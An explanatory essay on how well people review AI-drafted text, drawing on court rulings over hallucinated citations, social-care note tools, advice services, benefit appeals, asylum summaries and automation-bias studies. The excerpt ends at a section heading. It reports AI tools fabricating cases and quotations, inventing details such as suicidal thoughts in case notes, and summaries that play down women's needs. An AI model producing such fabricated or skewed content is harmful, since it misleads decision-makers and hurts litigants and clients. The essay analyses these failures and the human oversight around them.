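The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) arose from a dispute between divorced parents. The father wanted to move their two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who serves as a judge for a limited time, ruled that they should stay. In a second judgment, the acting judge refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the children remain at the school while he sought permission from a higher court. The father challenged that order before three judges.

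Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed errors in the second judgment's citations. Both sides agreed on 11 of them, although the table in the appeal judgment has 12 rows. Some case names were right, but their references led to unrelated decisions. Some quotations came from other cases or combined passages from two cases. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", didn't exist, yet the judgment cited it in five paragraphs. The acting judge had attributed some references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both legal teams agreed that the junior lawyer hadn't supplied any of the false ones.

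All three appeal judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Two thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She called AI hallucination the most plausible explanation, at least for the *Lubbe* case, but made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI. She hadn't asked him, because she thought it would be improper to discuss the matter away from the parties.

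Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She said she would have found that the father's right had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". In her view, a judge may use AI for summaries, research, editing and drafting support, but must verify the output and remain responsible for the judgment.

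Opperman also noted that when a lawyer cites a false case, the opposing lawyer has an incentive to expose it before the judge decides, but nobody has that role when the judge writes the decision. In this case, the father's lawyers found the errors only after the judgment had gone against him, and he had to appeal to raise them.

### The award that a Quebec court annulled

Three months earlier, on 22 April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court had gone further in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a public health body. An arbitrator had decided that a clause in their agreement could validly set a deadline for making claims. Sookman (2026) published long machine-translated excerpts from the judgment, which show that the award relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The references for the court decisions led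 to other cases.

The health body argued that the court shouldn't conclude that AI was involved without expert evidence. The judge answered that a civil case requires only that a fact be more likely than not. All the authorities the arbitrator cited for his own reasoning were fabricated, and genuine ones appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments. From this, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his task of reviewing the result. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

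The judge said that using AI to draft an award doesn't by itself invalidate it, and not every false reference does either. A court has to weigh how serious the failure was and whether it affected the outcome. Here the false authorities were central, so a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

However, fabricated authorities don't necessarily mean that the arbitrator delegated his judgment. He may have read the agreement, decided what the clause meant, and only then asked a model for cases to support his view. That would be careless, and the award would still rest on law that doesn't exist, but he would have made the decision himself. The evidence shows directly that nobody checked the references. It supports the claim of delegation less strongly, though the absence of even one genuine authority makes that claim more plausible.

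The two courts reached different outcomes partly because they had different powers. Opperman could reconsider the order about the school, using real cases, and she found it was right. The Quebec court was deciding whether to annul an award, not hearing an appeal on its merits. Its judge noted that on appeal a decision might survive a procedural defect if the result contained no error.

India's Supreme Court has taken a much stricter position. In a judgment of 2 July 2026, which Opperman quotes, it held that courts must set aside a decision if any hallucinated material entered the decision-making, even if it did not affect the result. This rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check. But if a South African court had applied it to the school case, the children's place would have become uncertain again, even though all three appeal judges thought the order was correct.

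### Whose judgment was it?

Both courts were concerned with whether the person with the power to decide had really made the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had dealt with the same problem years before in a case that involved no AI. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recounts that in 1999, as a trainee assisting the arbitrator Peter Reynolds, he wrote the first draft of the award in that case. The losing company discovered this from Reynolds's detailed bill and claimed that Reynolds had delegated his decision to a clerk.

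Reynolds won. The parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, and the court thought this could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But the assistant could never take over the decision. The question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Reynolds told Milo what he thought of the dispute before Milo began to write, and afterwards he restructured the draft and changed its substance. A judge or arbitrator who tells a model, "I find for the owner because the email came too late; write this up," works in much the same way. If the outcome and reasons instead come from the model, the human has to form an independent view after reading an argument for one side. Judges have long done this with their clerks' memos, but it is harder to prove afterwards that the view was independent.

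A signature makes the decision-maker responsible for the text, but it doesn't show whether that person read the evidence, considered the losing side's best argument or opened any of the cited cases. The Quebec arbitrator and the Johannesburg acting judge both issued their decisions under their own authority, and without the false citations, the parties would have had little reason to suspect anything.

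The test works only if the model makes visible mistakes. If an arbitrator accepts a model's entire reasoning and every citation happens to be correct, the award will look like careful human work. As models and citation checkers improve, courts may see fewer fabricated cases even if lawyers, judges and arbitrators delegate just as much.

Other evidence could help, such as a note of the arbitrator's provisional view dated before the draft existed, or an edit log that shows changes to the reasoning as well as the wording. Neither is conclusive, because an arbitrator can write a note that merely sounds thoughtful, and one who agrees with a draft after studying the whole file may leave it unchanged.

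Consent affects what help a decision-maker may use. Milo argues that parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a more substantive role, provided they know what they are agreeing to, and the association's construction service depends on such an agreement. The Los Angeles litigants haven't made one. Even in arbitration, if the parties agree to a draft that a human will review, their consent doesn't cover a draft that no one reviews.

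South Africa's Labour Court has found a way to deal with false citations without knowing whether AI produced them. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* describes the *Molawa* case, in which the chair of a disciplinary hearing had cited four authorities. Two didn't exist, and he had materially misrepresented a third. If he had relied blindly on an AI tool, the court reasoned, his ruling couldn't stand. If the errors were his own, his failure to explain them when he had the chance was initial evidence that he hadn't applied an independent mind. The court halted the hearing while the employees challenged his rulings.

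In October 2026, the same court dealt with another false citation, by a commissioner at the country's public body for conciliation, mediation and arbitration. He had relied on a judgment that didn't exist to let six dismissed postal workers pursue their claims, and its reference led to a case about immigration and spousal visas. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the court held that an arbitrator who researches with AI must confirm that a judgment exists and then read it to see what it decided. The court treated the commissioner's ruling as void because the law protected the insolvent postal service from such claims, so he would have been wrong even with a genuine citation.

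The news report also shows why reading the judgment matters. According to the report, the Labour Court judge referred to a recent appeal in which an acting judge "was found to have used AI hallucinations" and Opperman had called for "zero tolerance". Opperman had made no such finding, and "zero tolerance" comes from the Indian judgment she quoted. The error could have been the judge's or the reporter's, but a search for the case name would not have caught it, because *FJL v TGO* is a real case.

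## How are drafts used in social work, advice services and benefits decisions?

When a lawyer cites a false case, the opposing side has every reason to expose it. People who depend on social care, free advice or a state benefit often have nobody to challenge errors for them, and may never see the draft themselves. A social worker, a supervisor or an official then has to check it, and these reviewers have very different amounts of time and information.

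### Case notes from recorded visits

British social workers increasingly record a visit and let software draft the case note or assessment, much as doctors do with an ambient scribe. The charity CARE (2026) cites an Ada Lovelace Institute figure that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. The institute, an independent research body, also studied the tools in *Scribe and prejudice?*. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation, the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Most of the study's 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and outside experts.

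An AI draft of one social worker's note mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had discussed. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong person's name, or language about children that one social worker called "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting. Some dwelt on the weather or the family's pets when the important fact was that a child's parents were arguing fiercely at home. A reviewer who checks only the facts would approve a note with the wrong emphasis, because every sentence in it can be true.

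The interviewees disagreed about how much checking a draft needs. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the record. Others checked it line by line and saved no time. None thought that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work. The people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually careful, or they may have missed some errors. Interviews can't show which is true, and Bruff said that nobody knows how often such errors occur across the care system.

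A social worker who no longer writes the note may also lose some of the thinking that went into it. Ferguson and Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describe writing and recording as core parts of social work, though people often treat them as a burden. In Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, the Finnish social work lecturer Katri Ylönen worries that a sound recording misses visible signs. If the note omits that a client was visibly ill and anxious, a colleague who reads it may underestimate how serious the situation is. The social worker could describe such signs aloud during the visit, but Ylönen says that many interpretations form only afterwards.

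On the other hand, Bruff's interviewees felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. They may therefore notice more about the client, but less of what they notice may reach the record unless they add it during review.

Some faults are very hard to see in a single draft. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports a study in which AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Similar needs in women were more likely to be left out or described in milder terms. A social worker who reads one woman's summary can't see how the model would have described a man in the same condition. The social worker would have to check the original notes to see whether the summary plays down her needs.

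### What councils measure

Councils have mostly judged these tools by how much time they save. Bruff says this is partly because budgets are tight and partly because councils bought the tools to relieve overworked staff. Some councils also studied quality and involved people with experience of care, but others could not afford to.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the same webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. The council trained 1,100 people and let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. Savings among people who chose to use it may not carry over to the other 800. Morgan requires staff to edit every note and take ownership of it, and line managers check that records are personal and don't look machine-made. The managers' check could catch generic writing, but it might miss a fabricated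 detail about a particular child because that would also look personal.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), an adult social care pilot in Swindon cut the time for writing up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The assessment conversation itself also got shorter, from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which the department presents as a benefit too.

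A note-taking tool seems unlikely to shorten a conversation by a full hour. Morgan said manual recording used to take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. Even at 40%, removing it would save only 36 minutes of a 90-minute conversation. Perhaps Swindon changed something else at the same time, or people had less opportunity to explain what they needed. The department doesn't give the number of assessments or any measure of their accuracy, or say whether the 1.5 hours of writing includes a check against the conversation.

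### Caddy, with a supervisor before the adviser

Citizens Advice, a British charity network, helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and energy bills. Its trainee advisers used to send difficult questions to supervisors by chat, and the supervisors could not keep up. Caddy, an assistant developed with i.AI, the government's AI team, drafts the answer for the supervisor to check.

Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use the AI tool Caddy. The adviser talks to the client and types a question into Caddy, which searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor can edit the draft or add context, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser explains the answer to the client only after the supervisor approves it. Caddy's documentation, *Introducing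 Caddy*, confirms that the supervisor sees the draft first, so a hurried adviser can't read out an unchecked answer.

The adviser speaks to the client and can therefore catch some mistakes that the supervisor would miss by knowing only the rules. Suppose a client asks whether her housing support will change if her adult son moves in, and the adviser forgets to tell Caddy that he has a job. Caddy may draft an answer that is correct for a son without income, and the supervisor may approve it. The adviser can still notice the gap when explaining the answer, or the client can point out that her son works full-time.

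Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. Supervisors approved 80% of the answers, and response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. The 4 minutes should include the supervisor's check, since advisers receive an answer only after approval. Supervisors can miss errors in the answers they approve, so the approval rate isn't an accuracy rate, although Stanford Law School's account treats it as one. But supervisors rejected one answer in five, which suggests they weren't approving everything by habit.

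These results come from the organisations that built and used the tool. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that i.AI's early results covered more than 1,000 calls, and quotes its spokesman as saying Caddy works but is "not perfect". Vague questions produced weaker answers, and two websites did not cover every specialised benefits or debt problem.

Some advisers also found the wait for a supervisor too long. Citizens Advice is considering letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, and wants to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that need no further review. Either change would remove the supervisor from part of the work. An answer in the bank could also become wrong when the rules change, and even a correct one would not help if the question left out the son's job.

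Other advice services rely on one reviewer. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the debt charity Money Advice Trust, describes software that drafts a letter to confirm what an adviser told a client. In two pilots with more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed less than two to three minutes of editing. These are again the charity's own figures, and they don't show how closely the advisers read the letters.

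### Drafted rulings on unemployment benefit in Nevada

In Nevada, a Google model drafts rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the state holds hearings by video and transcribes them. The model compares the transcript with state and federal law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision. The appeals referee, the official who decides the case, has to verify the model's findings and the sections of law it relies on.

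Suppose a woman testified that she left her job because her employer moved her to night shifts and she had no childcare. A draft stating only that she "left voluntarily" would be accurate but omit her reason. The referee would have to remember the hearing or read the testimony to notice the omission.

The agency's estimate of the time saved leaves out the time needed to review the model's draft. An official quoted in The Nevada Independent said an employee takes an average of three hours to review a hearing and write the report, while the model takes five minutes to produce a ruling. If a careful review of that ruling takes two hours, the saving falls from 2 hours 55 minutes to 55 minutes. A critic in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the state would get the savings it wanted only if the review was very cursory. A later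 Nevada Independent article, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the system.

Ground News' *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a summary of the newspaper's report, adds that two state workers verify each draft before a referee signs it and that the contract required a 90% success rate. If that allows one wrong ruling in ten, the reviewers would have to find 100 faulty drafts in every 1,000. The state has tested the model on past appeals, but testing the model alone doesn't show how many of those 100 the reviewers would find.

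### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested a tool that summarises interviews with applicants. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The summary is meant to help officials get an initial understanding of a case, and they are not allowed to decide a claim based on it alone.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots. Officials logged 334 cases with an AI summary and 95 without one. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less with the summary, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Officials reported their own times, and the two offices were chosen because they were available.

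Technical specialists checked all the summaries before the officials saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants during the pilot, but it also means the evaluation can't show whether officials would have noticed those faults themselves. In normal use, the Home Office would have to either pay specialists to keep checking, which would use up some of the saving, or let the faulty summaries reach officials.

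The same filtering limits the finding on quality. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share with and without the tool, which is mildly reassuring about good summaries but does not show how bad ones would affect decisions. Interviewed officials felt that the summaries had not influenced them, though people are poor judges of such influence. About six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

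The summaries also lacked references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result. If a summary states that an applicant was detained once, an official has to search up to 50 pages to confirm this, and may stop at the first detention on page 12 and miss a second on page 41. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* stated that the Home Office had not yet used the tool operationally.

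### When the client can correct the text

| Draft | Reviewer | Time for review | Access to the source | Client's chance to correct it | Origin of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social work note | Social worker who made the visit | Two minutes to as long as the tool saves | Memory, and the transcript if available | When the client sees the record | Independent interviews; councils' own time savings |
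| Caddy's answer | Supervisor, then adviser | Part of a 4-minute response | Linked guidance; client's facts through the adviser | During the conversation | Citizens Advice and i.AI |
| Nevada ruling | Two state workers and a referee | No published measurement | Hearing transcript and law | After the ruling, in court | State agency |
| Asylum summary | Asylum official | About 49 minutes for the transcript, with the summary's help | Full transcript, without references | No routine chance before the decision | Home Office |

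Clients are often the best people to spot a factual error. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a patient's record that listed a serious nerve condition when the scan had found no sign of it. Patients caught errors of this kind themselves. In social care, Morgan noted that adults sometimes ask for their childhood files. They may then find a false statement, but years after others have acted on it.

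In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), 1,127 carers read about a care assessment with manual notes, AI notes that a social worker had checked, or AI notes that nobody had checked. Meers reported in the webinar that the unchecked version scored far worse on almost every measure of fairness. The checked version scored better than manual notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the client as a person. However, the carers judged an imagined case, and "checked" could mean anything from a two-minute skim to a line-by-line review.

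In Nevada, a claimant can challenge the ruling in court, but *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that the court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the referee overlooks the missing childcare, the woman may find it hard to get the mistake corrected later. The opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* in the same Nevada newspaper adds that claimants may not know about the tool and can't opt out.

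Asylum applicants are in an even weaker position. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses these tools in their cases. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries are more likely to misrepresent people whose first language isn't English. The Home Office could show applicants the summary before the decision, as the American construction arbitration service does with its parties. Many applicants would need an interpreter, and the extra step could take longer than the 23 minutes saved, but an applicant would know immediately that there had been two detentions.

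## How many errors get past the reviewer?

In Nevada, the number of claimants who receive a faulty ruling depends on how many of the model's faulty drafts the state's reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they make worse.

### A simple error model

Let p be the share of drafts that are faulty. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects. A reviewer can also spoil a sound draft, for example by replacing a correct dose with a wrong one, and h is the share of sound drafts that suffer this. The faulty texts that remain are the faulty drafts the reviewer missed plus the sound ones they spoiled:

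share of faulty final texts = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

Without review, the share would simply be p. Review improves on the raw drafts only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means that reviewers must repair more drafts than they spoil. Here are two invented cases with 1,000 drafts each:

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 (p = 10%) | 20 (p = 2%) |
| Corrected by the reviewer | 60 (d = 60%) | 6 (d = 30%) |
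| Missed | 40 | 14 |
| Sound drafts spoiled (h = 1%) | 9 | about 10 |
| Faulty final texts | 49 | about 24 |

Review halves the number of faulty texts from the weaker model, to 49, but raises the number from the better model from 20 to about 24. Clients are still better off with the better model, but they would be better off again if its drafts weren't reviewed. To avoid increasing the number of faulty texts, a reviewer has to catch at least 9% of the weaker model's faulty drafts, compared with 49% of the better model's.

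The 1% for spoiled drafts is a guess, but reviewers do sometimes introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly and told the model how to change others. Direct editing was precise but took more effort than instructing the model, which introduced errors.

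The error model leaves out severity. If the 14 missed drafts contain misspelled names and the six corrected ones contained dangerous doses, review has made patients safer even though the number of faulty texts went up. The model also classifies each draft as either faulty or sound, although a reviewer may fix two errors in a draft and miss a third. It doesn't count improvements to drafts that had no errors. Sharma's ophthalmologists made many such improvements, adapting generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected.

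Even p depends on who decides what counts as an error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two automated checkers on the same 100 drafted replies to patients. The physicians flagged errors in 57 of them and the checkers in 43 and 36, so a hospital that relied on the second checker would have estimated p at 36% rather than 57%. These 100 messages may not be typical.

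### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers often plant errors to measure detection, because they need to know where the errors are. Readers catch most errors when their task is to find them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, missing about one in nine, while a group of other specialists and trainees caught 80.0% and GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

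Reviewers can also do well when they know what the text should contain. *For the record* cites a 2018 study of dictated notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the doctors had composed the notes themselves, professional transcriptionists helped correct them, and errors were so common that any reviewer would have expected to find some.

The results are worse when professionals treat the machine's output as help with their own task. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3%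 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The averages probably understate the effect of the planted errors. The two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 points across all six cases after statistical adjustment. If the three unaltered suggestions helped both groups equally, the doctors given the altered ones lost about 28 points on each case with a planted error. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these doctors never saw the errors.

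Experienced reviewers do better when the AI is wrong, but they still make many mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got 19.8% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than they were unaided.

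*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a larger gap between inexperienced and very experienced readers. When software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the false mark. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that very experienced readers are unaffected by false marks, and the mammogram results suggest they aren't.

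In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) also tested caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits on difficult questions about benefits such as food stamps. Those without help answered 49% correctly. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set at levels from 53% to 100%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which appears to cover the same trial, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. However, a caseworker who would get half of the questions wrong alone can't recognise many wrong suggestions from memory. They would have to look up the rule each time, which is the work the chatbot was meant to save them.

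Comparable tests of lawyers are hard to find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested software instead, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources step by step. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer who deleted every citation it flagged would remove most of the fabrications but also many good authorities, so both d and h would be high.

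### The error model applied to 736 decisions

One experiment provides enough detail to calculate all three quantities. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 exam questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

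The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so p was 12.5%. The doctor finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a detection rate of 34%. The doctor finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions the model got right, so h was about 10%. The formula then gives a final error rate of 17.4%, compared with 12.5% if the doctors had accepted every answer from the model.

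The doctors did better than they had on their own but made the model's answers worse. In most of the 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it even though the model's answer was right. A reviewer editing a note can likewise introduce an error by changing a true statement to match a mistaken memory.

In all 31 successes, the doctor had known the right answer before seeing the model's. In another 44 decisions, the doctor and the model were both wrong at first, and the doctor never reached the right answer. Multiple-choice questions differ from drafts in many ways, and these doctors had to commit to an answer first, which reviewers of drafts don't have to do. But the result fits the caseworkers' problem, because a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge has little chance of noticing that a plausible statement is false.

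### Why professionals accept wrong drafts

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They attributed both to how people allocate attention. A doctor with 20 notes to sign can't examine every line equally closely, so they look hardest where they expect errors. This works well when faulty drafts look faulty, but the doctor can miss a sentence that a language model invented because it reads as smoothly as a true one.

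*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already viewed AI favourably. A reviewer may therefore notice that a paragraph is slightly wrong and leave it, because rewriting it would take five minutes.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from software. Across 560 assessments with advice, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25% in 67 cases. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their original judgments. The experts abandoned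 a correct judgment after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, whether or not they were short of time, but under time pressure their estimates in these cases were further from the truth.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong in 48 decisions. Doctors gave up the right answer in two of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, and in 15 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Citations also helped doctors accept correct answers, so removing them would do harm too.

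### Rare errors and declining vigilance

The second invented case assumed that the detection rate halves, from 60% to 30%, as faulty drafts become rarer, because reviewers learn from what they find. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day with the weaker model catches more than one faulty draft daily, so checking feels worthwhile. With the better model, a faulty draft arrives about every two and a half days, and at a detection rate of 30% the doctor catches one roughly every eight working days. In between, dozens of checks turn up nothing, and the faulty drafts the doctor misses also look like good ones.

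In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She was writing about operators who monitor industrial plants. Reading a draft is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to reviewers. But they face the same underlying problem, because automating most of a job leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly.

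The fall from 60% to 30% is not a measured effect. Most experiments with planted errors use far more errors than reviewers would meet at work. Half of the suggestions given to the doctors in Pakistan were faulty, as were nearly a third of the later ones in the mammogram study. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used a higher density of errors than its researchers found in practice, to compare readers efficiently with a limited sample. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a researcher needs about 5,000 reviews to observe 100 faulty ones.

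In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from a model, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). They changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 477 cases. Accepting the output of such a reliable model is usually sensible, and the gains can outweigh the occasional harm. But the good overall results reveal little about how the pathologists handled the 120 errors. The trial also didn't test the pathologists with a less accurate model, so it can't show whether rare errors made them less alert.

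Experiments could overstate or understate how many errors reviewers catch. When the error rate is high, such as three bad suggestions out of six, participants may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work. But researchers may also plant errors that are more convincing than a real model's typical mistakes, such as the Dutch scribe's "plant care", and participants could then catch fewer.

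### Why omissions are so hard to catch

To check a sentence in a draft, the reviewer looks for support in the source. To find an omission, they have to go through the source and check whether each important point appears in the draft. If a consultation contains 200 sentences and the note contains 30, the reviewer can check for fabrications by comparing those 30 sentences with the source, but needs to consider all 200 to be sure that nothing important is missing.

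Doctors check drafts of routine visits from memory, which fails most easily for things that seemed minor at the time. A patient might come in about her knee and mention on her way out that she has fainted twice. If the draft describes the knee perfectly but omits the fainting, a doctor who is already thinking about the next patient may find every sentence true and sign. *For the record* cites a study that classified 16.7% of omissions as serious enough to change diagnosis or management.

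Research on automation describes a related failure, in which a person assumes all is well because the system raised no alarm, and so fails to act. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes this from acting on wrong advice. A draft that doesn't mention the fainting may have the same effect, because the note looks complete and the reviewer assumes the software has already picked out everything that mattered.

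People omit things too. The emergency radiology study also examined 800 consecutive reports from ordinary practice and found 117 errors, most commonly omissions. A fair comparison therefore needs the error rate of documents professionals write themselves. A doctor who writes the note alone may also forget the fainting, but has to decide what to include, whereas a reviewer can approve the draft without making that decision.

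Most of the experiments above don't measure how often reviewers miss omissions. The researchers planted wrong diagnoses, wrong ratings or false marks on a scan, all of which were present in the material the reviewer saw. Reviewers probably catch omissions less often than the detection rates in these experiments suggest.

### Do professional and model together beat either alone?

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions, while results were better on tasks that involved creating content. It usually helped when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Most of the experiments predate today's language models.

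Early trials of language models gave similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors. Those with access to a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained almost none of its advantage.

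Later trials found that the model did help doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care decisions than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, a model improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. Doctors working with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* adds that the benefits may be larger for doctors trained in AI, but the doctors in Pakistan had been trained and still followed planted errors.

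These trials lag behind current models. The most recent one with planted errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and found that warning cues raised doctors' scores. The model's age matters less for detection rates, because the researchers choose the errors, but it matters a great deal for the comparison with the model alone, since a stronger model leaves fewer errors for a human to correct and makes each unnecessary change more harmful.

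Reviewers can catch a larger share of errors and still get a worse final result if there are more errors to catch. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either a human or an AI had read the images. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the radiologist would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Yet final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms.

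The finding that the model alone did better is also narrower than it seems. In most of these trials, somebody had already examined the patient, selected the relevant facts and written them down, and the model only had to reason from them. A social worker's draft begins with a visit, and the model isn't there to see that a client looks frightened when her brother comes in. In mediation, there may be no agreed right answer to score against. The trials suggest that adding a professional to a strong model doesn't automatically make its output more accurate. But the professional also gathers the facts and takes responsibility for the result, so the trials don't support leaving the professional out.

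### Are real reviewers more careful?

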